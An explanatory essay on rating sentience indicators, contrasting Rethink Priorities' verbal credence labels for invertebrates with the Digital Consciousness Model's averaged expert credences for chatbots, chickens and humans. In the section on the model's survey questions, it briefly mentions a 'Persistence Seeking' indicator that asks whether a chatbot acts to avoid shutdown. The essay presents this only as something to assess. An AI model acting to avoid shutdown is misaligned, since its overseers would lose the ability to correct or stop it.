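# Verbal labels and numeric credences for rating single indicators of sentience

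## What a rating of one sentience indicator says

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, especially good or bad feelings such as pleasure or pain. Nobody can observe it directly in another creature. People infer it in one another from behaviour, speech and a shared anatomy, but a crab cannot speak and has a very different nervous system, while an AI system may speak fluently and have no nervous system at all. To assess whether such a creature or system is sentient, researchers therefore look for indicators, which are properties they take as evidence of sentience, such as having nerve cells that detect injury or guarding a wound.

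Researchers usually organise this evidence in a table, with a row for each indicator and a column for each animal or system. Each cell holds a judgement about one indicator in one animal or system. In 2019 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes animal welfare, published a table of 954 cells, covering 53 indicators in 18 taxa (biological groups such as a species or a family). The nearest equivalent for artificial systems is in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), which rates 2024 chatbots, a simple 1960s chatbot called ELIZA, chickens and humans on 206 indicators. The paper uses "consciousness" to mean any subjective experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Rethink Priorities uses "sentience" in the same broad sense and keeps "valenced experience" for experience that feels good or bad.

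Filling in one cell of such a table looks easy. An experiment on crayfish shows why it isn't.

### Crayfish in a maze

Biologists distinguish fear, a reaction to a present danger, from anxiety, a wariness that continues after the danger has gone or that has no clear source. In *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*, Fossat and colleagues (2014) looked for anxiety in an invertebrate. They put crayfish, which prefer the dark but also like to explore, in an underwater, plus-shaped maze with two dark arms and two lit ones. Over ten minutes, 55 undisturbed crayfish spent on average 43% of their time in the dark arms and about 36% in the lit ones.

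The researchers then gave other crayfish repeated electric shocks, strong enough to make them try to escape by flipping their tails, and moved them to the maze, where there were no shocks. These crayfish rarely entered the lit arms and left quickly when they did. They avoided the light for at least half an hour, and the effect faded within ninety minutes. The shocks had not been paired with light, so the crayfish had not simply learned to associate the two.

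Shocked crayfish had more serotonin, a chemical messenger, in their brains, and injecting unshocked crayfish with serotonin made them avoid the light too. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug prescribed for anxiety in humans, made shocked crayfish return to the lit arms. The drug had no significant effect on unshocked crayfish's movement or the time they spent in the light, so the result is hard to explain by sedation or a general change in how the animals respond to light.

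Fossat and colleagues concluded that crayfish show a form of anxiety similar to that of vertebrates. Rethink Priorities held that the drug result significantly strengthens the case that crayfish have unpleasant emotional states. The maze experiment alone can't justify this further claim.

### Four questions about one cell

Suppose a researcher now has to fill in the cell for crayfish and anxiety-like behaviour. A single mark there could be an answer to any of these:

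1. Is the indicator present?
2. To what degree?
3. How good is the evidence?
4. How strongly would its presence support sentience?

There is good evidence that crayfish show anxiety-like behaviour. Their behaviour stayed changed in a new setting after the source of stress was gone, which is what researchers look for when they study anxiety in rodents. A "yes" still requires some extrapolation, because Fossat and colleagues tested one species, *Procambarus clarkii*, and the crayfish column in the Rethink Priorities table covers the whole family Cambaridae. The term "anxiety-like" describes only behaviour, so a rater can accept the finding without deciding whether the animal feels anything.

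Rating the degree to which crayfish have the indicator takes different data from rating whether they have it. *Serotonin but not dopamine controls the stress response* (2015), a follow-up by the same group, varied the strength of the shock. Below 4 milliamps, the shocks had no significant effect. From there, the crayfish avoided the lit arms more as the current increased, and after shocks of 10 milliamps they spent 8.4% of their time there, against 40% for unshocked controls. Chlordiazepoxide raised the figure only to 24%, although the researchers describe the drug as abolishing the behaviour. A plain "yes" leaves out these differences. Even so, the figures measure only how strongly the state shows on a given occasion. Comparing how fully crayfish and, say, rats have the indicator would require a common scale, which these experiments don't provide.

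Some indicators come in degrees because an animal can have the trait only partly. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a centralised nervous system. Octopuses have centralised brain structures, but two-thirds of their neurons are in their arms, which can move, taste and touch independently, so neither "yes" nor "no" describes them well.

A rating also depends on the quality of the evidence. A rater in the summer of 2014 would have had one study of anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish to go on. *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* (2017), from the same group, reports that crayfish also avoid light after losing a fight and suffering further attacks from the winner, and that chlordiazepoxide suppresses this avoidance too. Finding the same outcome with a different kind of stress is stronger evidence than repeating the shocks, although the work still comes from the same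 group. Outside that group, Perrot-Minnot, Banchetry and Cézilly (2017) found in *Anxiety-like behaviour increases safety from fish predation in an amphipod crustacea* that a small freshwater crustacean spends more time in shelter after shocks, and that the effect grows with the number of shocks.

The results on serotonin are less consistent. *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin* (2024) reports that added serotonin made the larvae of a swimming crab more anxious by the usual behavioural measure, as one would expect from the crayfish work. But in *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness* (2016), shore crabs lost their preference for the dark after exposure to fluoxetine, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. One would expect the opposite if serotonin worked in these crabs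 as it does in crayfish. Rethink Priorities also warns that journals favour surprising results, that the study of invertebrate emotion is young, and that some of its findings will turn out to be wrong. So a rater in 2014 and a rater now could write the same mark in the crayfish cell on very different grounds.

None of this shows the indicator's evidential weight, meaning how strongly its presence supports sentience. A biologist could accept every result above and still doubt that crayfish feel anything. Walters (2018), in *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, points out that scientists class a drug as a painkiller ultimately because humans report that it dulls their pain, so they cannot be sure that it is one in a distant species. The same applies to anti-anxiety drugs. Crayfish do resemble humans in more than behaviour, since chlordiazepoxide acts on receptors for the messenger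 GABA, and crustaceans have such receptors too. A shared mechanism is better evidence than a superficial resemblance, but it is disputed whether the mechanism comes with a feeling in crayfish, as it does in humans.

Rethink Priorities included plants and microbes in its table to compare animals with less likely candidates for sentience, and found that some plants move away from harmful stimuli. Such movement is therefore weak evidence of pain in an animal, even when we are certain the animal does it. An indicator is stronger evidence the more common it is in sentient beings relative to things that feel nothing.

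### From an indicator to a probability

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). In this field, a credence about an indicator is easily confused with a credence about sentience. Someone can have a credence of 0.9 that crayfish show anxiety-like behaviour and a credence of 0.1 that crayfish are sentient. The prior is the probability of sentience before taking the indicator evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which links the two, is the probability of a finding if the animal is sentient divided by its probability if the animal is not.

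Take a prior of one in six. Shiller and colleagues use that figure for every system they rate, partly because it makes the differences between the results easy to see, and they do not claim that it is correct. Now imagine 600 kinds of animal of which 100 are sentient and 500 are not. Assume, purely for illustration, that 60% of the sentient kinds and 20% of the others would behave as the crayfish did in the maze. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Among the 600 kinds, 60 sentient ones and 100 non-sentient ones would show the behaviour, so a kind that shows it has a posterior of 60 / 160, or 0.375. The same sum is shorter in odds:

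posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 5) × 3 = 3 to 5

This calculation assumes the behaviour is certainly present. If the rater's credence in its presence is instead 0.9, the calculation must also include the case where it is absent. In that case the probability of sentience would be 40 / 440, or about 0.09, since 40 sentient kinds and 400 others lack the behaviour. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.35, so a little doubt about presence changes the result only slightly. Doubt about the likelihood ratio can matter far more. If non-sentient kinds showed the behaviour as often as sentient ones, the ratio would be 1, and even certainty that the crayfish shows it would leave the probability of sentience at its starting value of one in six.

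### The trouble with ticks

Before 2019, the most influential table of this kind used ticks rather than words or numbers. In *Defining and assessing animal pain*, Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues (2014) set out criteria that they believed could show "beyond a reasonable doubt" whether animals of a given species feel pain. The criteria rest on two ideas. An animal in pain should respond differently to harmful and harmless events, in its body as well as its behaviour, and a harmful event should change what the animal is motivated to do afterwards, for instance by making it give something up to avoid a repeat. The table divides these ideas into 17 criteria and applies them to seven groups: mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles, fish, cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), decapods (crabs, crayfish and their relatives) and insects. A tick means that the group meets the criterion.

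The flaw is that a group earned a tick for a criterion if just one of its species met it. Rethink Priorities points out that the insect column covers more than six million species, which no single species could represent. A worse problem is that ticks from different species can be combined. *Pain in aquatic animals* (Sneddon, 2015), a later review, requires an animal to meet the criteria "in their totality" before it is considered capable of pain. Yet if 17 species each met one different criterion, their group would appear to meet all 17, even though none of its species did. By the same rule, one result in one species of crayfish is enough to credit every crab, lobster and shrimp with meeting a criterion.

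A blank cell in the table can mean either that an animal failed a test or that nobody has tested it, so counting ticks can mislead. In the version Walters reprints, under a heading which makes clear that one species is enough for a tick, decapods meet 14 of the 17 criteria, amphibians and reptiles together meet 9, and insects meet 8. Few biologists would conclude that a shrimp is a much better candidate for pain than a frog, or that a frog is barely a better one than a fly. Rethink Priorities itself began its project reasonably confident about amphibians and reptiles and unsure about invertebrates. The more likely explanation for decapods' higher count is that researchers have run more of the relevant experiments on crabs and crayfish than on frogs and lizards.

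Sneddon's 2015 version of the table fixes that last defect by putting "Not yet" in the cells where evidence is lacking. But it also merges mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians into one column of land vertebrates, which makes the grouping even coarser. The column has a "Yes" for animals that give themselves painkillers, and the fact that nobody had shown this in amphibians or reptiles appears only in a footnote.

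The one-species rule still has some merit, because nobody has data on most species and close relatives tend to share their anatomy, so a discovery in one trout is some evidence about other bony fish. Rethink Priorities kept the rule in its own table but used smaller groups, giving ants, honey bees, cockroaches and fruit flies a column each where Sneddon and colleagues had one for all insects. The problem remains for the groups that are still large. The spider column covers some 45,000 species, and the plant column relies heavily on the few plants that move fast enough for people to see.

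Even with smaller groups, a tick records only that an indicator is present, not how sure the rater is. Walters calls the 17 criteria "reasonable but not equally informative", but a tick for injury-detecting nerve cells, which even nematode worms have, looks the same as a tick for giving something up to avoid pain.

Two scales have since replaced the tick. In the 2019 table, the raters at Rethink Priorities chose a verbal label from a fixed list, such as "likely yes", "lean no" or "unknown". Each label other than "unknown" stands for one quarter of the range from 0 to 1. The raters decided whether the published studies were sufficient for a judgement and, if so, how likely the taxon was to have the feature. For the Digital Consciousness Model, Shiller and colleagues asked experts for their numeric credence that a system has a given indicator. Where an indicator comes in degrees, "has" means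 that the system has enough of it to count as evidence. Shiller and colleagues use the answers to calculate the probability that the system is conscious.

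## The verbal labels of the invertebrate sentience table

Rethink Priorities spent ten months on its 2019 table, and much of the difficulty was finding the evidence. Few studies directly test whether an invertebrate is sentient. An experiment on how cockroaches remember places may be relevant, but a search for "invertebrate welfare" won't find it. The team therefore reviewed the literature separately for each combination of indicator and taxon. Twelve of the 18 taxa are invertebrates, from octopuses to a nematode worm with 302 neurons. The other six, included for comparison, are chickens, cows, humans, plants and two groups of microbes.

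The 53 indicators cover anatomy, reactions to harmful events, learning, cognitive sophistication, trade-offs between competing motives, mood, responses to drugs, and navigation. The team made the list long so that it would not have to decide in advance which theories of consciousness to trust.

### How a cell gets its label

Where the team judged the studies sufficient, it picked one of four labels, each of which stands for a credence bucket, or range of probabilities. Two further entries have no range. Rethink Priorities defines all six as follows:

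| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Likely no | Credence of 0–25% that the taxon has the indicator |
| Lean no | 25–50% |
| Lean yes | 50–75% |
| Likely yes | 75–100% |
| Not observed | Only indirect studies exist; one would expect them to reveal the indicator, and they didn't |
| Unknown | No direct or indirect evidence |

A few rows, such as average lifespan and number of brain neurons, contain a figure or short comment instead of a label. The cells link to the studies the team consulted, often with a quotation or remark, so readers can check the labels.

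The ranges give the words a fixed meaning. In conversation, one person may use "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, but here "likely yes" begins at 75%. The drawback is that credences of 0.76 and 0.99 get the same label, although the odds are about 3 to 1 for the first and 99 to 1 for the second.

Coarse verbal labels lose more information when the indicator is stronger evidence. In the illustrative figures for the crayfish in the maze, the prior is one in six and the likelihood ratio is 3. A credence of 0.75 that the behaviour is present then gives a probability of sentience of about 0.30, and a credence of 1 gives 0.375. If only 2% of non-sentient kinds showed the behaviour, instead of 20%, the same credences would give 0.66 and 0.86, so "likely yes" would cover a much wider range of probabilities.

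The credences concern only whether an indicator is present. The team considered adding a second axis for degree of presence but decided against it for simplicity. Adjacent ranges also share an endpoint, so a rater who finds the evidence exactly balanced could choose either "lean no" or "lean yes", though neither describes that judgment.

Rethink Priorities warns that its credences are "not necessarily well-calibrated in all cases", because the evidence is thin and some taxa have been studied far more than others. Raters are well calibrated if about 60% of the things they believe with 60% confidence turn out to be true. If the labels are well calibrated, at least three quarters of the "likely yes" cells should turn out to be correct as research improves. Later experiments can test the labels because indicators such as whether a crab guards a wound are observable, but ratings of sentience itself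 cannot be checked this way.

Deciding whether the studies are sufficient also takes judgement, as with the cell for self-recognition in ants. The usual test is to mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it touches the mark. Cammaerts and Cammaerts (2015) reported that ants pass. When a reader asked why the table ignored this result, Rethink Priorities replied that it knew of the paper but considered the journal potentially predatory, meaning it may publish almost anything for a fee. It kept the cell at "unknown" and promised to add a comment. Critics thought the results were too tidy, since even some chimpanzees fail the test. Another reader offered to bet $50 that the result would replicate, but lost confidence after hearing an academic's opinion of the researchers.

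The team's caution seems right, but it stretches the definition of "unknown", which is supposed to mean that there is no evidence. Here it means that there is one study the team doesn't trust, and a reader can learn this only from the comment attached to the cell.

### Cells for crayfish and honey bees

In its written results, Rethink Priorities counts both "lean yes" and "likely yes" as positive. By that count, crayfish have 54% of the indicators and honey bees 63.3%. The ratings in individual cells are based on very different kinds of evidence.

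The crayfish cell for fear or anxiety is positive because of the maze experiment by Fossat and colleagues. The write-up makes one error in describing the experiment, stating that the shocked crayfish avoided light for at least 24 hours, whereas Fossat and colleagues found that the effect faded within ninety minutes. The table has a separate row for animals that change their behaviour for more than 24 hours to avoid harm, so a rater who trusted the longer figure might wrongly count the maze experiment towards that row as well.

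The table has two rows for nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect injury. A taxon meets the loose definition if it responds to potentially damaging events, and the strict one only if somebody has identified the cells. According to Rethink Priorities' *Invertebrate sentience summary of findings part 1*, all twelve invertebrate taxa meet the loose definition, but nobody has investigated the strict one for half of them. The evidence on crayfish falls between the two definitions. Puri and Faulkes (2015) found sensory neurons in crayfish that respond to high temperatures, and the animals flip their tails or walk away when something very hot touches them. They don't react to cold or to certain chemicals that don't damage their tissue. The neurons may be specialised nociceptors, so "lean yes" seems to suit this evidence.

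The table's cell for opioid-like receptors in crayfish is positive because researchers have identified receptors that resemble the ones opioids act on in humans. But when the team compiled the table, nobody had studied whether opioids dull a crayfish's reaction to harm.

The honey bee column contains a direct negative result, which is rare in the table. Some injured animals will choose food or water that contains a painkiller, which suggests that they want relief. Groening and colleagues (2017) offered bees a morphine solution, and injured bees showed no greater preference for it than uninjured bees did. The injured bees ate more overall, probably because an immune response takes energy.

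*Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 2* explains that the finding that injured bees did not seek out morphine is only mild evidence against pain, because the drug may not work on that injury or may spoil the taste of the food. Nuñez and colleagues (1983) also found that morphine seems to relieve bees after an electric shock, which is evidence for pain. So a rater could be confident that the injured bees did not seek out morphine and still learn little about whether bees feel pain.

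Another cell covers a more demanding ability, uncertainty monitoring, which means being able to tell how sure one is. Perry and Barron (2013) trained honey bees on a visual task that rewarded correct choices and punished wrong ones, and let them leave a trial without choosing. The bees left more often when the task was hard, which raised their success rate. Rethink Priorities calls this partial evidence. A bare "yes" would overstate the finding, because a bee might also learn to leave whenever two patterns look alike, with no sense of its own uncertainty.

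### One species for a whole column

The rule that one species can stand for its taxon changes what all these labels mean. Read literally, "likely yes" in the crayfish column means a credence of at least 75% that some species in the family Cambaridae has the indicator, not that a particular crayfish has it.

The probability that a given species has a trait can be far lower than the probability that at least one species in its group does. Suppose a group has 100 species, each with an independent 2% chance of having some trait. Any one species should then get a firm "likely no", but the chance that at least one has the trait is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so the group should get a "likely yes". Real species are not independent, because close relatives tend to share traits, and in a perfectly uniform group the two probabilities would be the same. Rethink Priorities mostly chose taxa that it hoped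 were fairly uniform. Still, the fruit fly column covers a single species and the spider column a whole order, so the same label can be a much weaker claim about a spider than about a fruit fly.

Negative labels, by contrast, are hard to justify. To rate all spiders "likely no", a rater would need reason to think that no spider has the indicator. Such evidence is hard to find because studies seldom report negative results, which probably helps explain why the table has so few direct negatives.

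The crab column, for example, combines evidence from different species. The evidence that crabs touch a wound repeatedly comes from an edible crab that had lost a claw. The evidence that they give up a dark shelter to avoid shocks comes from the shore crab *Carcinus maenas*, and the evidence of a threat display after a shock comes from *Chasmagnathus granulatus*. The example of tool use is boxing crabs, which defend themselves with sea anemones.

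The range of species a column covers can matter as much as the evidence about them. Bumblebees have learned to pull a string to reach sugar water and to roll a ball into a hole, but they belong to a different genus from honey bees, so this evidence does not count toward the honey bee column. The written results include only a recommendation to test honey bees for tool use. By contrast, evidence from boxing crabs counts for all crabs.

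### What humans can do unconsciously

In addition to the 18 taxa, the table has a column on whether each indicator can operate unconsciously in humans. The team filled it in by the same procedure and with the same labels, but here a "yes" counts against the indicator. If a person can do something without experiencing anything, an animal that does it may have no experience either.

Reflexes are the clearest cases of responses that can occur unconsciously. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand back through a short nerve pathway, before the signal reaches the brain and the pain begins. Waldhorn (2019) points out in *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?* that even comatose patients may withdraw a leg from a pinch. Waldhorn counted a process as conscious if people can claim it as intentional, report it and act on it, with accuracy that others can verify. By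 this standard, the indicators most likely to occur unconsciously include almost all the reactions to harmful events, as well as simple forms of learning such as habituation, in which an animal stops reacting to something harmless.

Crayfish get a positive label for flipping their tails away from a hot probe, but the human column suggests that this label is weak evidence of feeling. Anxiety-like behaviour is stronger evidence. Waldhorn notes that people can describe their moods in detail, even though they may have no control over them.

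One weakness of the column is that "can" sets a very low bar. Waldhorn cites a Canadian man who drove a car and beat his mother-in-law with a tyre iron, apparently while sleepwalking. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal in 1992. If sleepwalking counts as unconscious, this one case is enough to show that humans can navigate and use tools unconsciously, just as one boxing crab is enough for crabs. Waldhorn notes that this doesn't mean people usually drive without experience, and that a process which is unconscious in humans may still be conscious in an animal whose survival depends on it in a different way.

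### Why the table has no weights and no total

The labels treat all 53 indicators alike, but the indicators differ enormously in evidential weight. Classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dog comes to salivate at a bell, is weak evidence. Schukraft reports in *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3* that researchers have demonstrated it in the severed spinal cord of a rat. Learned helplessness, which looks like a sign of depression, occurs when an animal that has suffered unavoidable shocks stops trying to escape avoidable ones. A single cockroach leg, still attached to its own cluster of nerve cells but cut off from the brain, reportedly shows the basic pattern. By contrast, Rethink Priorities considers some form of centralised information processing probably necessary for consciousness, so a confident "no" for that indicator would outweigh many "yes"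 ratings for others.

Rethink Priorities nevertheless assigned no weights, so readers of the table have to supply their own. It judged that assigning weights would take more scientific and philosophical work than the project allowed, and that any it could defend would span ranges too wide to be useful.

This is one reason the team advised against judging a taxon by the percentage of indicators it satisfies. Another is that the percentage depends on somewhat arbitrary choices about what to include. The team left out language, for instance, because no invertebrate could satisfy it. Some indicators also don't suit some animals. Octopuses mostly live alone and show no noticeable change when kept in isolation, so the row on the harmful effects of isolation isn't evidence about whether they can suffer.

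The written results give the percentages all the same, and describe the invertebrates roughly in that order. Rethink Priorities reports these shares:

| Taxon | Positive labels | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 71.4% | 20.4% |
| Honey bees | 63.3% | 30.6% |
| Octopuses | 63.2% | 28.6% |
| Crabs | 57.2% | 36.7% |
| Crayfish | 54% | 34% |
| Ants | 50% | 48% |
| Cockroaches | 42.9% | 49% |
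| Nematode worm (*C. elegans*) | 40.8% | 44.9% |

Fruit flies rank above octopuses, and the worm with 302 neurons is close behind the cockroach, which has nearly a million in its brain. Rethink Priorities warns against concluding that the animals near the top are "more conscious". They are mostly the ones that scientists have studied most. Across taxa, the share of unknowns and the share of indicators present have a correlation of −0.86, partly because negative labels are so rare that a taxon with fewer unknowns almost has to have more positives. The worm and the sea hare are more informative, since biologists have studied both intensively and the evidence of sentience is still not strong.

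The rows that are easiest to fill are often the least informative. All twelve invertebrate taxa move away from harm, a reaction that some plants also show. Trade-offs between motives, such as giving something up to avoid a shock, are much harder to explain as reflexes, but Rethink Priorities found no evidence of them in 76.7% of the relevant cells. Counting positive labels gives both kinds of row the same weight.

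One reader asked for a single "sentience score" for each animal, starting at 1.0 if every label was "likely yes", with points deducted for other labels. A researcher on the team replied that the indicators are not equally important, and that the context in which an animal displays one often changes how much weight it deserves. The team published no overall probabilities with the table, and Rethink Priorities later debated whether to publish them.

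### The same labels in the Welfare Range Table

The labels were also used in a project on animals' welfare ranges. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an individual can be in at one time. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* rates 11 farmed species on more than 90 indicators, which the project calls proxies, using literature up to August 2022.

The four labels kept almost the same ranges, but "unknown" became a credence of exactly 50%, with "lean no" ending just below it and "lean yes" starting just above. This closed the gap in the middle of the 2019 scale. The later simulations described in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* instead give an "unknown" indicator a zero probability of being present unless the user chooses a higher one for that species.

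The search rule also changed. In 2019, a finding in one species had counted for the whole group. Now reviewers had to judge whether it held for the farmed species itself. If nobody had studied a trait in that species, they looked at its family and then its order, and used what they found if it seemed likely to apply. This makes the label more useful to anyone interested in that species.

Rethink Priorities then checked the ratings in two ways, first for consistency between species. Reviewers had rated honey bees "lean yes" and pigs "lean no" for transitive inference, which means working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. The reviewers had held the two animals to different standards. The team applied the lower standard to both and moved pigs to "lean yes", without any new evidence about pigs. The boundary between "no" and "yes" had depended on how strict the reviewer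 was, even though each label had a fixed probability range.

For the second check, someone other than the taxon's original reviewer re-examined 15% of its traits. These checkers never changed a positive label to a negative one or the reverse, but they did change a few "unknown" cells to "lean yes".

The check is decent evidence that a second reader of the same literature will agree on which side of 50% a cell belongs. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the table contains very few negative labels, so even fairly careless reviewers would seldom disagree about direction. The check also measured agreement between readers, who could both be wrong if the published studies are. The reported result doesn't show how often the checkers would have swapped "lean yes" for "likely yes".

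The few changes they made fit a bias that the project admits to. Most of its reviewers were academics, trained not to say that an animal has a trait until they can convince their peers. "Lean yes" requires only a credence above 50%, but the reviewers entered "unknown" whenever they found no relevant literature, even where a reasonable person might have guessed from what related animals do.

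## Expert probabilities in the Digital Consciousness Model

The credences in the Digital Consciousness Model come from a survey of experts, with a question for each of the 206 indicators. For questions with obvious answers, such as whether a chatbot is made mainly of carbon-based molecules, Shiller and colleagues entered the value themselves.

Sixteen experts rated the 2024 chatbots, and six of them answered every question. Two experts rated chickens. Shiller and colleagues supplied one set of answers for humans and one for ELIZA themselves because they thought these cases uncontroversial. They recruited the experts by emailing specialists in what the systems can do, and did not require expertise in consciousness. They paid those who finished the whole survey.

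The experts judged only whether an indicator is present. Shiller and colleagues decided how strongly each one counts, and a different group of 13 consciousness experts rated the theories those weights depend on. This division makes sense because someone who knows what chatbots can do may have no view on what consciousness requires. It works only if the experts can answer the questions without a view on consciousness, which is harder for some indicators than for others.

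The samples are small. If only the six full surveys cover an indicator, one expert changing an answer from 0 to 1 raises the average by a sixth. For chickens, the same change raises it by a half.

### What the experts had to answer

Each indicator has a name, a short description and a question. One is Spontaneous Expressions of Valence, where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Its question is whether the system spontaneously shows behaviour "typically associated with positive or negative experiences", such as cries, facial expressions or emotional language, in a way that is "not clearly instrumental or externally prompted".

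This question is fairly clear for a chicken but much less clear for a chatbot, which writes only in reply to some input. One expert could reasonably say that nothing a chatbot does is unprompted. Another could point to a chatbot that says it is delighted by a question about tax, though nobody asked about its feelings. The two experts agree about what chatbots do, but the first might answer 0.05 and the second 0.8.

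Shiller and colleagues point out that chatbots are known to mimic human-like characters, so behaviour that seems human may need a very different explanation. But the experts are asked only about the behaviour. An expert who lowers the credence because the emotional language is probably copied from human writing is judging how much weight the behaviour should carry as evidence. If the weight in the model already allows for imitation, the model discounts the same behaviour twice.

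Many of the questions are worded broadly so that they apply to both animals and machines. The question about nociceptors, for example, refers to "dedicated information pathways or sensors" that detect damage to the system, and doesn't mention nerve cells. An expert on chatbots then has to decide whether a sensor that reports a failing processor in a data centre is part of the chatbot.

Other questions are about things that nobody has observed, so an expert's credence is partly a guess about what an experiment would find. For Persistence Seeking, the expert judges whether the system acts to avoid being shut down, or would if it could. For Goal Representation Detection, the expert judges whether a probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activity, could reveal that the system is pursuing a particular goal, such as getting the user to say "canary". Outside researchers can't closely inspect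 the newest commercial models, and Shiller and colleagues warn that findings about last year's open models may not hold for this year's.

A high credence in an indicator can mean that a system probably has a limitation. Inattentional Blindness, for example, is the failure to notice something unexpected while busy with a demanding task. It is on the list because it suggests selective attention, which several theories connect with consciousness.

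The Navigation Performance question is about how well the system does at mazes and video games, but experts have to answer it with a probability. An answer of 0.7 could mean that the system navigates fairly well, or that the expert is 70% sure it navigates well enough to count. Shiller and colleagues accept that, for indicators that come in degrees, experts' credences may partly reflect the degree to which the system has the indicator.

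### From a credence to a run of the model

If four experts answer the question about spontaneous expressions with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the model's later calculations use only the average, 0.4.

The core of the model treats every indicator as an observed fact, either present or absent, even if the property comes in degrees, so it can't use 0.4 directly. Instead, the computer makes a random draw in which "present" has a 40% chance. It does the same for the other indicators, using their own averages, and the result is a complete list of properties for one imaginary chatbot. The model then calculates how likely that chatbot is to be conscious, as if the list were certain.

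Shiller and colleagues repeat this for hundreds of random lists and average the results. In 500 lists, the indicator with a credence of 0.4 would be present in about 200, give or take about 11. Each run treats every indicator as definitely present or absent, so uncertainty about the indicators shows up only as differences between runs.

This preserves the difference between credences of 0.76 and 0.99, which both fall under the label "likely yes". An indicator with a credence of 0.76 would be absent from about 120 of the 500 lists, and one with a credence of 0.99 from about 5.

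The method also affects how certain the final results look. The lists and results are nearly identical between runs if most credences are close to 0 or 1, but the lists vary a lot if most are near 0.5. Results vary less between runs for humans than for the other systems, which Shiller and colleagues attribute partly to less doubt about whether humans have the indicators and partly to the smaller number of experts. The second reason calls for caution, because a narrow spread can simply mean that few people answered.

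### What the average hides

If one expert is certain that chatbots have an indicator and another is certain that they don't, their average probability is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if neither has any idea. In the first case, one expert is badly wrong or they have understood the question differently, and a conversation between them might settle it. In the second, they may need a new experiment.

For a single indicator, this loss does not change the model's output. If the computer picked one of the two disagreeing experts at random for each list and used that person's answer, the indicator would still be present in half the lists.

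It does make a difference when the experts disagree in the same way about many indicators. The list includes Fear, Sadness, Disgust, Jealousy, Panic Response and other signs of emotion. For ten such indicators, one of two experts might think emotional language is always enough and answer 1 each time, while the other thinks it is never enough and answers 0. If the model ran separately on each expert's answers, half the runs would have all ten indicators and half would have none.

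If the model uses the averages, it draws each indicator separately with a chance of 0.5. About 98% of the lists have between two and eight of the ten indicators, and only one in 1,024 has them all. Nearly every run therefore simulates a chatbot with only some of the signs of emotion, although neither expert believes the chatbot is like that.

Shiller and colleagues can run the model on one expert's answers at a time, and they plan to compare the full surveys this way. For the published results, they averaged the experts' answers so that they could also include the ten partial surveys. This is understandable with so few experts, but it means the published spread combines each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement between experts.

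Drawing the indicators separately causes a similar problem even when there is only one expert. Suppose the expert gives indicator A a credence of 0.8 and indicator B 0.9. With separate draws, both are present in 72% of the lists and both are absent in 2%. But if a system can show A only when it also shows B, both should be present in 80% of the lists and both absent in 10%.

Some indicators are so similar that drawing them separately produces very odd systems. Adoption of Novel Means is about whether a system takes up methods it has not used before, and Novel Strategy Development is about whether it develops strategies it has not used before. If both have a credence of 0.5, half the lists will include one without the other.

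Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that drawing each indicator separately is unrealistic. They expect most related indicators to be present or absent together, so more of the lists should contain many indicators and more should contain few. Separate draws produce too many lists with a middling number, which makes the results less extreme than the experts' beliefs justify.

### Vague questions and theory-laden ones

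Some of the questions have a yes or no answer, such as whether a system uses neurotransmitters, the chemical messengers of the brain. For others, experts had to interpret vague terms, judging whether a system shows "meaningful variation" in its responses or can complete tasks with "a significant number" of steps. An expert who counts five steps as significant can give a very different credence for the same chatbot than one who requires a hundred.

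The welfare range team could correct such a difference between its pig and honey bee ratings by applying one standard to both. Averaging instead produces a number between the two standards, which may not match what anyone meant by the question.

A question is theory-laden if the answer depends on a disputed theory as well as on what people observe. Shiller and colleagues give the example of Consistent Preferences, which is about whether a system shows "consistent patterns in its choice behavior", systematically preferring or avoiding certain activities across different contexts.

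Suppose a chatbot that can choose between tasks picks poems over spreadsheets 80% of the time. An expert who thinks a preference is just a stable pattern of choices will give a high credence that the chatbot has preferences. Another expert, who thinks that preferring something involves wanting it, may give a low credence because the chatbot might be reproducing choices that people describe in its training text. More trials of the same kind wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

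Experts would also have to agree on what counts as one chatbot. The same model behaves differently under different system prompts, which are instructions from the company that deploys it, and at different temperature settings, which control how random its replies are. If it prefers poems under one system prompt and spreadsheets under another, one expert could see a single system with inconsistent preferences, while another could see two systems with consistent ones.

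This matters most when an expert's theory of preferences is tied to a view about machine consciousness. An expert who believes that only conscious beings can have preferences, and who doubts that chatbots are conscious, will give Consistent Preferences a low credence. The model will treat this as evidence against consciousness, although it only restates the expert's doubt. An expert who already believes that chatbots are conscious can bias the result in the other direction. Asking hundreds of experts wouldn't help if most of them shared the same starting view.

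The wording of some indicators reduces the problem. By its description, Curiosity "need not be consciously experienced", and the question for Fear is about "fear-like behaviors" such as hiding. But Emotional Understanding requires "understanding beyond simple pattern matching", and critics and defenders of chatbots disagree about whether chatbots have that.

Shiller and colleagues suggest recruiting experts with a wider range of views, including people with no opinion on digital consciousness, and checking whether experts' ratings correlate with their belief in machine consciousness. They also want a stated sampling strategy and tests of whether the sample is large enough. Outside this project, *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (West, 2026) recommends formal expert elicitation for policy on possibly sentient beings. This established method makes experts'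 value judgements explicit.

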